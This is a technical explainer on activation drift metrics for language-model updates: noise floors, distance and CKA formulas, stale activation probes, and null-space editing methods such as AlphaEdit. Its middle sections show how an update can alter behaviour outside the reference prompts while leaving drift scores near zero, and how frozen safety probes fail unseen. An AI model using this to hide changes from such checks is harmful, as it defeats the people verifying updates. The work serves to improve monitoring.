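# What Activation Drift Metrics Miss Outside Their Reference Prompts

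## What does an activation drift metric measure, and what is its reference set for?

An activation drift metric measures how much an update has changed a neural network's internal computations. An engineer runs the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts, records the intermediate values each version computes, and measures the difference. Much of the recent work concerns language models, which developers keep changing long after release by training them further on new data, correcting facts in them, or compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. A drift metric quickly shows how much such a change disturbed the model, without anyone having to grade its answers.

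The metric's reading holds for the prompts in its reference set, but it is harder to determine what that reading implies about other text users might send.

### Layers, positions and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, about thirty in the mid-sized models that researchers usually study. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and those of earlier tokens. A final step turns the last token's vector from the top layer into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

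An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the network computes for an input at a particular layer and token position. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) writes it as $h_{\ell,j}$, the output of layer $\ell$ at position $j$. This vector depends only on the tokens up to position $j$, so many studies measure at the last token of the prompt, the only position that depends on the whole text. It also depends only on the weights of the layers up to $\ell$. If an update changes nothing below layer 30 and the engineer records layers 7, 13 and 22, the true difference is exactly zero.

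### From two models to one number

The *baseline model* is the stored earlier version, and the *updated model* is the version after fine-tuning (further training), editing or other training. A model produces activations only when it runs on an input, so comparing the two models' activations requires running both on the same text. The *reference set* is the set of prompts used for this comparison. Because both models receive the same prompts, any difference in their activations comes from the models or from the hardware and software that run them.

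The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) puts each model's activations for $N$ inputs into a table with $N$ rows and defines a similarity measure as a function of the two models' tables. The measure does not depend on what the models would compute on any other prompt.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) follows this routine. Before training, the researchers stored the baseline model's activations on 100 held-out examples for each of four tasks, at layers 7, 13 and 22. After every 400 training samples, they ran the partly trained model on the same examples and compared the new activations with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

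A run like this yields thousands of comparisons. The *drift score* summarises them in one number that measures how far the two models' activations differ on the reference set. Some teams keep one score per layer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends a table of drift by layer at every saved checkpoint, alongside a separate check on the model's output probabilities.

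A drift score deserves attention only if it exceeds the *noise floor*, which is the difference measured between two runs of the unchanged model under different numerical conditions, such as different batch sizes (the number of requests the server processes together). The runs differ because computers round as they add, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. *DiFR* (2025) explains that on a graphics processor this order varies with the batch size, the kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) and the hardware.

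In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured this floor in the activations of three open models. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size moved the activation at the last prompt token by a median of 0.5% of its length in Gemma-3-4B, 1.0% in Qwen3-8B and 1.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9% of the Llama and Qwen vectors were identical to the last bit. A 1% drift that clearly indicates a change in one set-up can therefore be just rounding in another.

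Batch size itself may not be the cause. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) examined output probabilities, not activations, and found that batch size hardly mattered as long as the server kept the same kernels, whereas a different selection of kernels produced the full noise. The two results are consistent if a new batch size changed the order of addition in Khatri's runs, which is plausible. Either way, the sensible alarm threshold is above the largest value found when the baseline is compared with itself several times, using the same prompts, layers and formula as the real comparison and the same variation in serving conditions.

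Drift is harder to measure on text that the model generates, because the text can differ between runs. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size led the same model to generate a different token in 25% of cases by the twentieth generated token. Comparing activations at that position would mix drift with the effect of different text. Measuring on the prompt, or feeding both models the same fixed continuation, avoids this.

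### Three formulas

$x_i$ is the baseline's activation on prompt $i$, and $x'_i$ is the updated model's activation on the same prompt, at the same layer and position.

The *relative distance* is the length of the movement divided by the length of the original vector:

$$d_i = \frac{\lVert x_i - x'_i \rVert}{\lVert x_i \rVert}$$

Khatri's percentages are medians of this quantity. It gives one value per prompt, and a team then averages or otherwise summarizes the values. It doesn't measure the direction of a shift, so a shift that makes the model refuse more requests gets the same value as an equally long shift that has no effect.

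The *distance between mean activations* averages over the prompts first and compares afterwards:

$$D = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x'_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \right\rVert$$

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it, one benchmark at a time, to compare Llama and Qwen models after different kinds of fine-tuning on mathematics. The measure responds to a displacement that many prompts share, while movements in opposite directions cancel. The cancelling has one advantage: rounding noise that points a different way for each prompt should mostly average out, so the noise floor of $D$ ought to be lower. (This is an inference from the formula; Khatri did not test it.)

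*Linear CKA*, short for centred kernel alignment, takes a different route and asks whether the prompts still stand in the same relation to one another. Subtract the mean activation from every $x_i$, then fill an $N \times N$ table $K$ with the dot products of all pairs of prompts. Do the same for the updated model to get $K'$. The measure is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K'^{\,2}_{ij}}}$$

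A CKA value of 1 means the two sets of activations are equivalent, so a natural drift score is $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$. Linear CKA does not change when all the activations are rotated together, scaled by a common factor or shifted by the same vector, according to Klabunde and colleagues' overview of the measures. An update could therefore shift every activation by the same large vector and leave CKA at exactly 1.

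The formulas give quite different readings of the same event:

| What the update does to the activations | Mean relative distance | Distance between means | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same vector $v$ on every prompt | above 0 | length of $v$ | 0 |
| Adds $v$ on half the prompts, subtracts it on the other half | above 0 | 0 | usually above 0 |
| Rotates them all together | above 0 | usually above 0 | 0 |
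| Moves one prompt in 1,000 by its own length | 0.001 | 0.001 of that prompt's length | usually near 0 |

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports an average cosine distance of about 11% after standard fine-tuning and about 5% after self-distillation, a gentler training method. It also tracks a second quantity, because an average distance does not show whether representations all moved together or rearranged among themselves.

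Thresholds do not carry over between measures either. In *The Geometric Canary* (2026), compression to 8 bits produced an average drift of 1.4% by CKA and 5.3% by Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. For the instruction-tuned version of the small model SmolLM-135M, CKA gave the larger figure, 18.3% compared with 13.4% by Procrustes. Khatri's rounding noise reached 1.3% in relative distance but never took CKA below 0.995. Rounding noise could therefore set off an alarm at 1% drift if the measure were relative distance, but not if it were CKA.

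### Why teams want the number

Teams measure activation drift mostly because it is quick and easy. Running a hundred prompts takes seconds to minutes, the prompts need no correct answers, and the same script works at every checkpoint. A full re-evaluation after each update would take far longer, so teams want a hint of what to re-test first.

*The Geometric Canary* gives some reason to trust drift as a sign of lost accuracy, since it found a correlation above 0.92 between the two for each measure it tried. But the disturbances in its drift tests included added random noise and compression, which have broad effects that are likely to show on almost any prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same correlation would hold for an update aimed at one topic.

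Activation monitors are clearly worth re-testing after the model changes. These monitors are probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and flag, for example, harmful requests or personal data. Teams tend to train a probe once, on one version of a model, and keep using it as the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four such targets on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and applied them to versions of the two models after twelve kinds of update. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing).

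Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, reduced a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when applied to a quantized model. About one in seven fine-tuning cases ended with an AUC below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. The probe's target also mattered. Across all cases, probes for personal data had a large drop 57% of the time, compared with 8% for probes of refusal behaviour.

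A stale probe keeps producing scores, so its failure is, in Duan's words, "invisible without remeasurement". The model had rarely lost the information, though. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a follow-up test, a correction fitted without labels on pairs of old and new activations repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. Duan interprets these results to mean that fine-tuning moved the internal direction the frozen probe relied on.

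If that is right, the choice of drift measure matters. A linear probe depends on a fixed direction, so applying the same rotation to all activations is enough to break it, yet linear CKA stays at 1 under such a rotation. Relative distance looks like the safer trigger for rechecking probes. This is an inference, because Duan predicted which probes would fail from information available before testing the updated model and did not try drift scores. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) provides some indirect support. Its probes take as input the angles between a prompt's activation and those of a fixed set of anchor prompts in the same model. A shared rotation does not change these angles, and the probes held up better after updates than standard ones did.

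Regulation adds to the demand. The EU AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices both accept certain changes that a developer declared in advance. As Usama and Qadir note in *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), this presupposes evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer declared it would.

### The blind spot

A drift score alone is poorly suited to supplying that evidence, because the model can change on some inputs without moving the score beyond its noise floor. The set of such inputs is the score's *blind spot*. Suppose the reference set consists of English trivia questions and an update changes the model's answers to medical questions in Korean. If the update barely affects the computations behind the trivia answers, the score correctly stays low, because the activations it summarises barely moved.

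An activation drift metric can usually detect some updates aimed at prompts outside its reference set, because different prompts share much of a network's computation. An update aimed at Korean medicine may well change activations on English trivia too. How much it does so depends on the update and the prompts, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models with high similarity on one set of inputs are not necessarily similar in general.

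Averaging can also produce a misleadingly low score, for a different reason. Suppose a reference set has 1,000 prompts, ten of them in Korean, and an update moves the activations for those ten by half their length and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean relative distance is then 0.5%, less than the rounding noise that Khatri found in Llama. The recorded distances already contain the evidence of this change, and breaking them down by prompt or by *stratum* (a defined group of inputs, such as one language) reveals it. Usama and Qadir found the same problem when measuring decisions rather than activations. In their experiments, an edit could look local on average while completely rewriting one stratum.

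The opposite error is a high score with no change in behaviour. If an update rotates the activations at one layer and the next layer's weights undo the rotation, relative distance can be large while every output stays the same. Klabunde and colleagues note more generally that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar activations. This error leads to some unnecessary re-testing. Missing a change that appears only outside the reference prompts is worse, because nobody recorded the activations that would reveal it, so finding it requires running both models on other prompts.

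## How can an update change a model and leave its reference activations as they were?

A finite set of reference prompts gives a layer only some of the inputs it could receive. An update can therefore change the layer's response to other inputs without changing its response to those prompts. For a linear layer, we can derive when this happens in a few lines of algebra.

### One layer

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, and a matrix $W$ turns an input vector $k$ into the output $Wk$. Run the reference set through the baseline model and collect every vector that reaches this layer, one for each token of each prompt. Make these vectors the columns of a matrix $K$, so that the layer's outputs on the reference set are the columns of $WK$. If an update adds $D$ to the weights, the outputs become

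$$(W + D)K = WK + DK.$$

If $DK = 0$, the layer's outputs on the reference set stay the same. The rest of the network computes from these outputs and from values the update did not change, so every later activation and output probability on the reference prompts also stays the same. Relative distance, distance between means and 1 − CKA are therefore all zero.

$DK = 0$ means that every row of $D$ is perpendicular to every column of $K$. The directions perpendicular to all the columns make up the *null space* of the reference inputs. $K$ needs a column for every token, even if the team only measures drift at the last one, because later layers mix information from earlier tokens into the last. An update can also change several layers at once, using the null space of each. If the lowest changed layer produces its old outputs, the next changed layer receives its old inputs, so the same argument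 applies to it.

Take a layer with three input numbers and two output numbers:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The reference inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Neither uses the third coordinate, which is the only one that $D$ reads.

| Input | Baseline output | Updated output | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), in the reference set | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
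| (0, 1, 0), in the reference set | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1), outside it | (1, 0) | (6, 0) | 5 |

Replacing the 5 with 500 leaves the drift score at zero but changes the output for $(1,0,1)$ to $(501,0)$. The score therefore doesn't limit how much the output can change outside the reference prompts. This change matters only if some real prompt produces $(1,0,1)$. If no text ever moves the third coordinate, the score misses the update, but the update is harmless.

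An update can also leave the reference activations unchanged if it alters only the outgoing weights of a non-linear unit that outputs zero on every reference input, because those weights are multiplied by zero.

### Small overlaps

If the reference input $(1,0,0)$ is replaced by $(1,0,0.01)$, the baseline output is still $(1,0)$, but the updated layer gives $(1.05,0)$. The output has moved by 0.05, which is 5% of the baseline output's length. The output for the other reference input does not change, so the mean relative distance over the two inputs is 2.5%.

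That distance is above all of Khatri's bfloat16 medians (0.5% to 1.3%), so it would probably clear the noise floor on a real model with similar noise. But if $D$ had a 1 where it now has a 5, the mean relative distance would be 0.5%, no higher than the lowest of those medians, and the output for $(1,0,1)$ would still double from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same 0.5% would be clearly above the noise, so whether the metric misses the change depends partly on the number format.

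The general rule is short. Let $u$ and $v$ be vectors of length 1, and let the update be $D = c\,v u^{\top}$, which reads the input along $u$ and writes $c$ times what it finds along $v$. It moves the output for an input $k$ by $c\,|u \cdot k|$. Over the $n$ columns of $K$, the squared movements add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert D k_i \rVert^2 = c^2\, u^{\top} K K^{\top} u .$$

If $u$ is an eigenvector of $KK^{\top}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the sum is $c^2\lambda$ and the root-mean-square movement per column is $c\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. Each eigenvalue therefore measures how large the reference inputs are along its eigenvector. If $\lambda$ is zero, an update along $u$ leaves the reference activations unchanged, and if $\lambda$ is small, it barely changes them unless $c$ is large.

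### Counting dimensions

If a layer's inputs have $d$ numbers and $K$ has $r$ independent columns, the null space has $d - r$ dimensions. Since $r$ cannot exceed the number of columns, a reference set with fewer than $d$ vectors always leaves an exact null space. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix that knowledge-editing methods usually rewrite takes inputs of 14,336 numbers. A hundred prompts of 20 tokens supply at most 2,000 vectors, so the null space at that layer has at least 12,336 dimensions.

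Swapping one reference input for another tilts this space but does not shrink it. With $(1,0,0.01)$ and $(0,1,0)$ as the reference set, an update whose top row is $(-0.05, 0, 5)$ again leaves the reference activations exactly unchanged, but the updated model maps $(1,0,1)$ to $(5.95,0)$.

Adding an independent input shrinks the space. The three inputs $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0.01)$ leave no exact null space, so only $D = 0$ satisfies the condition. However, the smallest eigenvalue of $KK^{\top}$ is about 0.00005, because the inputs have almost no component along one direction. Large reference sets are often like this. They have many more vectors than the layer has input dimensions, so there is often no exact null space, but the vectors can still have almost no component along some directions.

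A developer can design such an update by projecting it into the null space, or by training the model to match the baseline on chosen prompts. An update can also come close by accident. In plain gradient descent, each training example changes $W$ by a matrix whose rows are all multiples of that example's input to the layer. The total update therefore acts only on directions spanned by the training inputs, and it changes the layer's output for a reference input only to the extent that this input overlaps with them. (Adam, the most common optimiser, rescales each weight's step separately, so the relation is no longer exact.) Training data about one topic would leave the reference activations unchanged if its inputs were perpendicular to the reference inputs, but in practice there will almost always be some overlap.

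### AlphaEdit

Knowledge editing provides a real example of an update designed to stay in the null space of a sample. Knowledge-editing methods change single facts in a model by rewriting a few weight matrices, without retraining. They usually rewrite the last matrix of a feed-forward block, which researchers interpret as a kind of memory. Its input, the *key*, encodes a subject and a relation, such as "The latest Olympic Game was held in". Its output, the *value*, encodes the answer, "Paris". An edit should map one key to a new value and leave the values of all other keys unchanged.

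MEMIT, an earlier method, adds a penalty for disturbing other keys and accepts a compromise between the two aims. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed a projection instead. They follow the usual practice of drawing 100,000 subject–relation–object triples at random from Wikipedia and computing their keys, which become the columns of $K_0$. They then find the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, discard those with eigenvalues above 0.01, and stack the remaining ones in a matrix $\hat U$. The projector is $P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}$. AlphaEdit applies $DP$ in place of $D$, and if the discarded eigenvectors cover everything that the sample uses,

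$$(W + DP)K_0 = WK_0 .$$

On this basis, Fang and colleagues claimed to prove that the edited model's output does not change when someone asks about the preserved knowledge. Their proof requires eigenvalues of exactly zero. They concede in a footnote that these are rare in practice, so they use the cut-off of 0.01.

In the three-input example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.00005, well below the cut-off of 0.01, so the rule treats its direction as free. Projecting the original $D$ onto that direction gives an update with a top row of roughly $(-0.025, 0, 5)$. This update moves two of the three reference outputs by 0.025 each, or 2.5%, and sends $(1,0,1)$ to about $(5.98, 0)$. The projection mostly protects the reference outputs, but a second edit of the same kind would double the change to 5%.

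Fang and colleagues also ran something close to a drift check. They recorded activations on 1,000 factual prompts, made 2,000 edits, recorded the activations again and plotted both sets in two dimensions. With AlphaEdit, the two sets of points lay on top of each other in all three models they tested, whereas other editing methods visibly shifted the points.

After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, LLaMA-3-8B preferred the new answer on 98.9% of the edited prompts, up from 7.9%. On prompts about related subjects, which the edits were not supposed to affect, the share on which it preferred the correct answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The plots showed little sign of either change. But they compare the two clouds only as wholes, so they don't show whether a prompt-by-prompt score would have stayed below its noise floor.

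### How well the protection holds

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured the disturbance directly. They took the distance between the old and new outputs of the edited layer on the protected keys,

$$\lVert (W + D)K_0 - WK_0 \rVert_F ,$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This amounts to an activation drift score for one layer, with the Wikipedia sample as its reference set. In exact arithmetic with an exact null space it would stay at zero. In LLaMA-3-8B it rose steadily over 2,000 edits, and it was often higher than under MEMIT, which uses no projection.

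Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the cut-off. $K_0K_0^{\top}$ typically has no zero eigenvalues at all, so the true null space contains only the zero vector, and each edit leaks a little into the protected outputs. (They give the cut-off as 0.02, not 0.01, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Their repair partly supports this diagnosis. They restore the penalty for disturbing $K_0$ to the objective and periodically recompute the projector to cover facts edited earlier as well. After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits, LLaMA-3 with both changes still produced 89% of the edited answers and scored 59 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Without the penalty, it produced none and scored 10. But it collapsed in the same way when they kept the penalty and left earlier edits out of the projector, so the leak cannot be the only cause. GPT-J, an older model, kept at least 95.9% of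 its edits with or without either change.

The measured leak is a total over the whole sample, so with 100,000 keys, a single output typically moves by that total divided by about 316. Liu and colleagues did not compare this movement with the rounding noise of an unchanged model. Their result therefore shows that the protected outputs move, but not that an ordinary drift score would detect the movement.

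In the preprint *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the projection has much effect. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen eigenvalues exceed AlphaEdit's default cut-off, so $P$ removes only a few dozen directions out of thousands. It is therefore almost the identity matrix, which would leave every update unchanged. When they switched the projector off and kept everything else the same, the scores for edited facts, paraphrases and related facts hardly changed in most of the settings they tried.

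Most of the protection came from another term in AlphaEdit's objective, a penalty on the size of the update with strength $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$. At $\lambda_{\text{reg}} = 10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing continued, and performance collapsed. From $10^{-3}$ upwards, they stayed bounded. Between $10^{-3}$ and 1, the average score varied by only 0.8 points on Llama, 0.4 on Olmo and 1.6 on Qwen. So the penalty seems to work mainly by keeping the updates from growing out of control, and careful tuning adds little.

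Yang and colleagues also lowered the cut-off so that the projector removed more directions. Related facts survived better, but the edits and their paraphrases succeeded less often. Storing new facts apparently requires directions that the Wikipedia sample also uses, so protecting the sample more strictly leaves fewer directions available for edits.

One team finds no null space, and another finds that nearly every direction passes as null. Both findings can be true of the same matrix because the Wikipedia keys use a few dozen directions heavily and thousands of others weakly. None of the weak directions has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, but nearly all have eigenvalues below 0.01. An update spread over thousands of these directions can still disturb the sample noticeably, especially if the update is large. This probably explains why limiting the update's size helps more than controlling its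 direction.

The cut-off also has no natural scale, because the eigenvalues of $KK^{\top}$ grow with the length of the inputs and, if the team sums over the sample instead of averaging, with the number of prompts. A threshold of 0.01 can therefore be strict for one layer or model and lax for another.

The preprint includes one direct look at activations. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues recorded the last-token activation for each edited prompt and for ten neighbouring prompts, before and after editing. AlphaEdit moved the neighbours clearly further than FisherEdit did at layer 4, the lowest edited layer. FisherEdit drops the projection and instead makes it costly to change weights to which the model's predictions are sensitive. At layer 8 the gap was smaller, which they put down to the disturbance that layer 8 already receives from the edited layers below it. The same effect should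 weaken AlphaEdit's projection higher up, since AlphaEdit computes each layer's protected keys from the unedited model. Once layer 4 leaks, layer 8 no longer receives quite those keys. (This last step is an inference, as the preprint does not test it.)

FisherEdit also has a reference set. Yang and colleagues estimate each weight's sensitivity from 1,000 MMLU questions, so the method protects the model most directly on text that resembles those questions.

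### More edits, other models

If small leaks accumulate, problems should appear after many edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original code and extended it. They measured only behaviour, so their results are indirect evidence about activations.

At 2,000 edits they confirmed the main scores. LLaMA-3-8B preferred the new answer in 99.3% of cases (98.9% in the original) and the correct answer on related prompts in 69.0% (67.9%). They could not reproduce the scores for generated text, which was often incoherent. A fault in the text-generation code explains some of this, but the problem remained in the edited models after that code was replaced. A model can apparently pass tests that compare the probabilities of two answers and still generate incoherent text.

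At 5,000 edits, all four models Suresh and Hariharan tested fell to between 48% and 49% on the edited facts. That is about what guessing would give, because the test measures which of two answers the model prefers. By 10,000 edits GPT-J was back at 97.8% and LLaMA-3-8B at 69.4%, while GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2-3B had not recovered. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, and Liu and colleagues found no such dip for GPT-J at 5,000 edits. Both studies found that LLaMA-3-8B had lost its edits by 5,000. Its general abilities also declined over the longer run, with its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, falling from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

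The method also failed on some newer models at the original 2,000 edits. Qwen2.5-3B reached 99.8%, but Phi-3 and Gemma-2 reached only 48.9% and 45.3%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in architecture caused this. In Gemma-2, for example, a normalisation step rescales the edited layer's output before the rest of the model receives it. This affects whether the edit produces the answer the editor wanted, but the null-space argument still holds because identical outputs remain identical after any rescaling.

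A fixed sample has another weakness, which Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, had already pointed out. AlphaEdit computes $P$ once, from knowledge the model had at the start, so the projection does not cover facts that later edits add. Only a separate penalty protects those. EvoEdit updates the projector after each batch. It passes the new keys through the current $P$, finds the directions $Q$ that survive, and subtracts them:

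$$P_{\text{new}} = P - QQ^{\top}.$$

Lyu and colleagues prove that the updated projector exactly covers the original sample and all edits so far if the method discards no small directions. When they use a cut-off to discard them, which they need for numerical stability, they can only bound the error. The subtraction also shows that extra data closes a null space slowly, because a batch of n new keys can remove at most n dimensions.

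### What follows for a drift score

The same algebra applies to a drift metric, with the reference set in place of the sample of knowledge that these studies protect. The reference set determines which directions count as used, and the noise floor replaces the eigenvalue cut-off. The metric misses a change of size $c$ along a direction if $c$ times the reference inputs' overlap with that direction is too small to raise the score above the noise floor.

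Exact invisibility is therefore a limiting case. With a small reference set, it is always possible to change the model and leave the reference activations exactly as they were, but an update would normally have to be designed to do this. With a large and varied set, even a method designed to leave the sample's activations unchanged altered them measurably. Updates that barely change the reference activations are a more realistic worry. No single figure describes how visible such an update is, because the same update can be above the floor on one reference set and below it on another.

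The steady growth that Liu and colleagues measured suggests comparing each version of a model with a fixed early baseline as well as with the previous version. A team that compares only with the previous version could pass hundreds of small updates, each below the noise floor, and never notice their combined effect. Comparing with the baseline would reveal at least the part of that effect that appears on the reference set.

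A team that holds both models can also compute $D$ by subtracting the old weights from the new. A large $D$ with a drift score near zero means that the change lies mostly in directions that the reference inputs use weakly or not at all. Nobody in these studies tried this check. With AlphaEdit's default cut-off, almost any update to Llama-3 would look suspicious, because nearly every direction counts as unused. A cut-off based on the measured noise floor would make more sense. Even then, the team could not tell from the weights which inputs use the changed directions.

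## How much does the score depend on which prompts are chosen?

Mathematically, an update can score high on one reference set and zero on another. How often real scores differ that much has to be measured. Most of the available measurements compare separately trained models rather than a model before and after an update, so they are only indirect evidence.

### The same models on different data

In the largest test, reported in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) ran 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, from everyday photographs to satellite and medical images. On each dataset they computed linear CKA for every pair of models, which gives 2,016 scores. For every pair of datasets, they then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores.

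The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So if models A and B are more alike than A and C on one dataset, they usually are on another. But a Pearson correlation doesn't change when all the scores on one dataset shift by the same amount. If every pair of models scored 0.2 lower on satellite images than on photographs, the correlation would still be 1.

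The levels did change. Pairs of supervised models, which learn from labelled images, were very similar on photographs of pets but much less so on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Earlier work by Brown and colleagues, which the study cites, also found that a subset of a single data distribution gave different scores from the whole but ranked the models in the same order. Rankings are enough for someone choosing between models, but a team with a fixed alarm threshold also needs the level to stay the same across prompts.

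How consistent the scores were depended mainly on the training objective, and much less on architecture or size. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, had the most consistent similarities. Comparisons between supervised models and image–text models, which learn to match pictures with captions, had the least consistent ones. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, and that the resulting features carry over badly to images without those categories. If so, the drift score of an update that teaches new categories should depend heavily on whether the reference prompts contain them. (That is an inference, since they tested no updates.)

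The results also depended on the dataset. Datasets of the same broad type tended to give similar results, while results from the aircraft photographs and the two medical datasets differed from almost all the others.

For language models, the closest equivalent is Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They computed CKA for 276 pairs drawn from 23 open-weight models, counting each model's pairing with itself, on four prompt sets:

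- 1,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of general prose
- 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K
- 1,000 harder problems from MATH
- 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods

The scores from GSM8K and WikiText agreed relatively poorly. Potter and colleagues still reached their main conclusion on all four prompt sets, that models with more similar activations cooperated better in simple games. In a word-guessing game, a rise in CKA from 0 to 1 was associated with 88% more correct guesses when they measured CKA on WikiText, and with 58% to 63% more on the other three sets. They report no difference in effect size between the sets.

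They contrast this with the image study, where the link between similarity and behaviour did depend on the dataset. In that study, similar activations went with similar accuracy on most narrow datasets, such as flowers or pets, but hardly at all on ImageNet. The two studies looked at different kinds of behaviour, so they do not really contradict each other. A drift check also compares only one pair of models, so its score could change noticeably with the prompts even if a trend across hundreds of pairs does not.

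The method used by Potter and colleagues would make a poor drift metric because it averages CKA over every pair of layers, including layers at different depths. On WikiText, the model phi-4 scored only 0.92 with itself.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Klabunde and colleagues point out that two classifiers can look alike because the test inputs are easy. Inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify their differences. They are discussing outputs, but there is similar evidence for activations.

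In *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They then distorted 10% of the test images and measured how similarly the two models represented each image. The models represented the distorted images less similarly than the untouched ones. This happened with every type of distortion, not only the one designed to fool one of the two models, where a gap would be expected.

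This suggests that a reference set of clean benchmark questions will understate how much two models differ on messier traffic. The effect may well be weaker when one model is an update of the other. Models with different starting weights can end up responding differently to inputs their training data did not cover, whereas an updated model starts with the baseline's responses to unfamiliar inputs and keeps them unless the update changes them.

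### From separate models to an update

When CKA is close to 1, as it usually is after a light update, a small difference in CKA can change the drift score, $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$, by a large factor. If CKA is 0.999 on one reference set and 0.98 on another, the values differ by only 0.019, but the drift score is twenty times larger on the second set. In the image study, pairs in the middle of the similarity range varied most between datasets. Pairs with very high average similarity varied little, but even that variation could mean a large relative difference in drift.

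An update can also concentrate its changes on one topic, whereas there is no particular reason to expect the differences between two independent training runs to be concentrated that way. The correlation of 0.756 is therefore not an estimate of how well drift scores transfer between prompt sets, and the true correlation for drift scores could be higher or lower. Only the weaker point carries over, that the level of a similarity score depends on the inputs as well as the models.

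Kolling and colleagues also report a comparison much closer to a drift check. They compared GloVe, which assigns a fixed vector to each word, with three versions that other researchers had modified to remove gender stereotypes. One version had hardly changed, while a subset of the words had changed considerably in the other two. In all three, words that define gender, such as "waiter" and "waitress", changed most. The stereotyped words that the modifications were meant to correct, such as "doctor" and "nurse", changed less. Someone who checked only the stereotyped words would have underestimated the change.

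### Too few prompts

CKA also depends on the number of prompts. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed linear CKA between two independently generated sets of random vectors. With 200 vectors of 8,192 numbers in each set, the result was 0.976. Measured as 1 − CKA, the drift is only 0.024, even though the two sets are unrelated.

The error comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products, $K$ and $K'$. Each diagonal entry is a vector's dot product with itself, which is always positive. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the entries off the diagonal are comparatively small. Both tables are then close to multiples of the identity matrix, so CKA scores them as almost identical.

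For $N$ independent Gaussian vectors with $d$ numbers each, a short calculation gives an expected score of about

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+N}.$$

With $d = 8192$ and $N = 200$, the predicted score is 0.976, which matches the experiment. Lowering the score to 0.1 would take about 74,000 vectors.

Tang and colleagues remove the error with an existing unbiased estimator. It sets both diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde K'$, and computes

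$$H(K,K') = \frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde K') + \frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf{1}\;\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K'\mathbf{1}}{(N-1)(N-2)} - \frac{2}{N-2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\tilde K'\mathbf{1}\right],$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The last two terms replace the usual centring. Debiased CKA is then

$$\frac{H(K,K')}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(K',K')}}.$$

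For the random vectors above, it gives 0.001.

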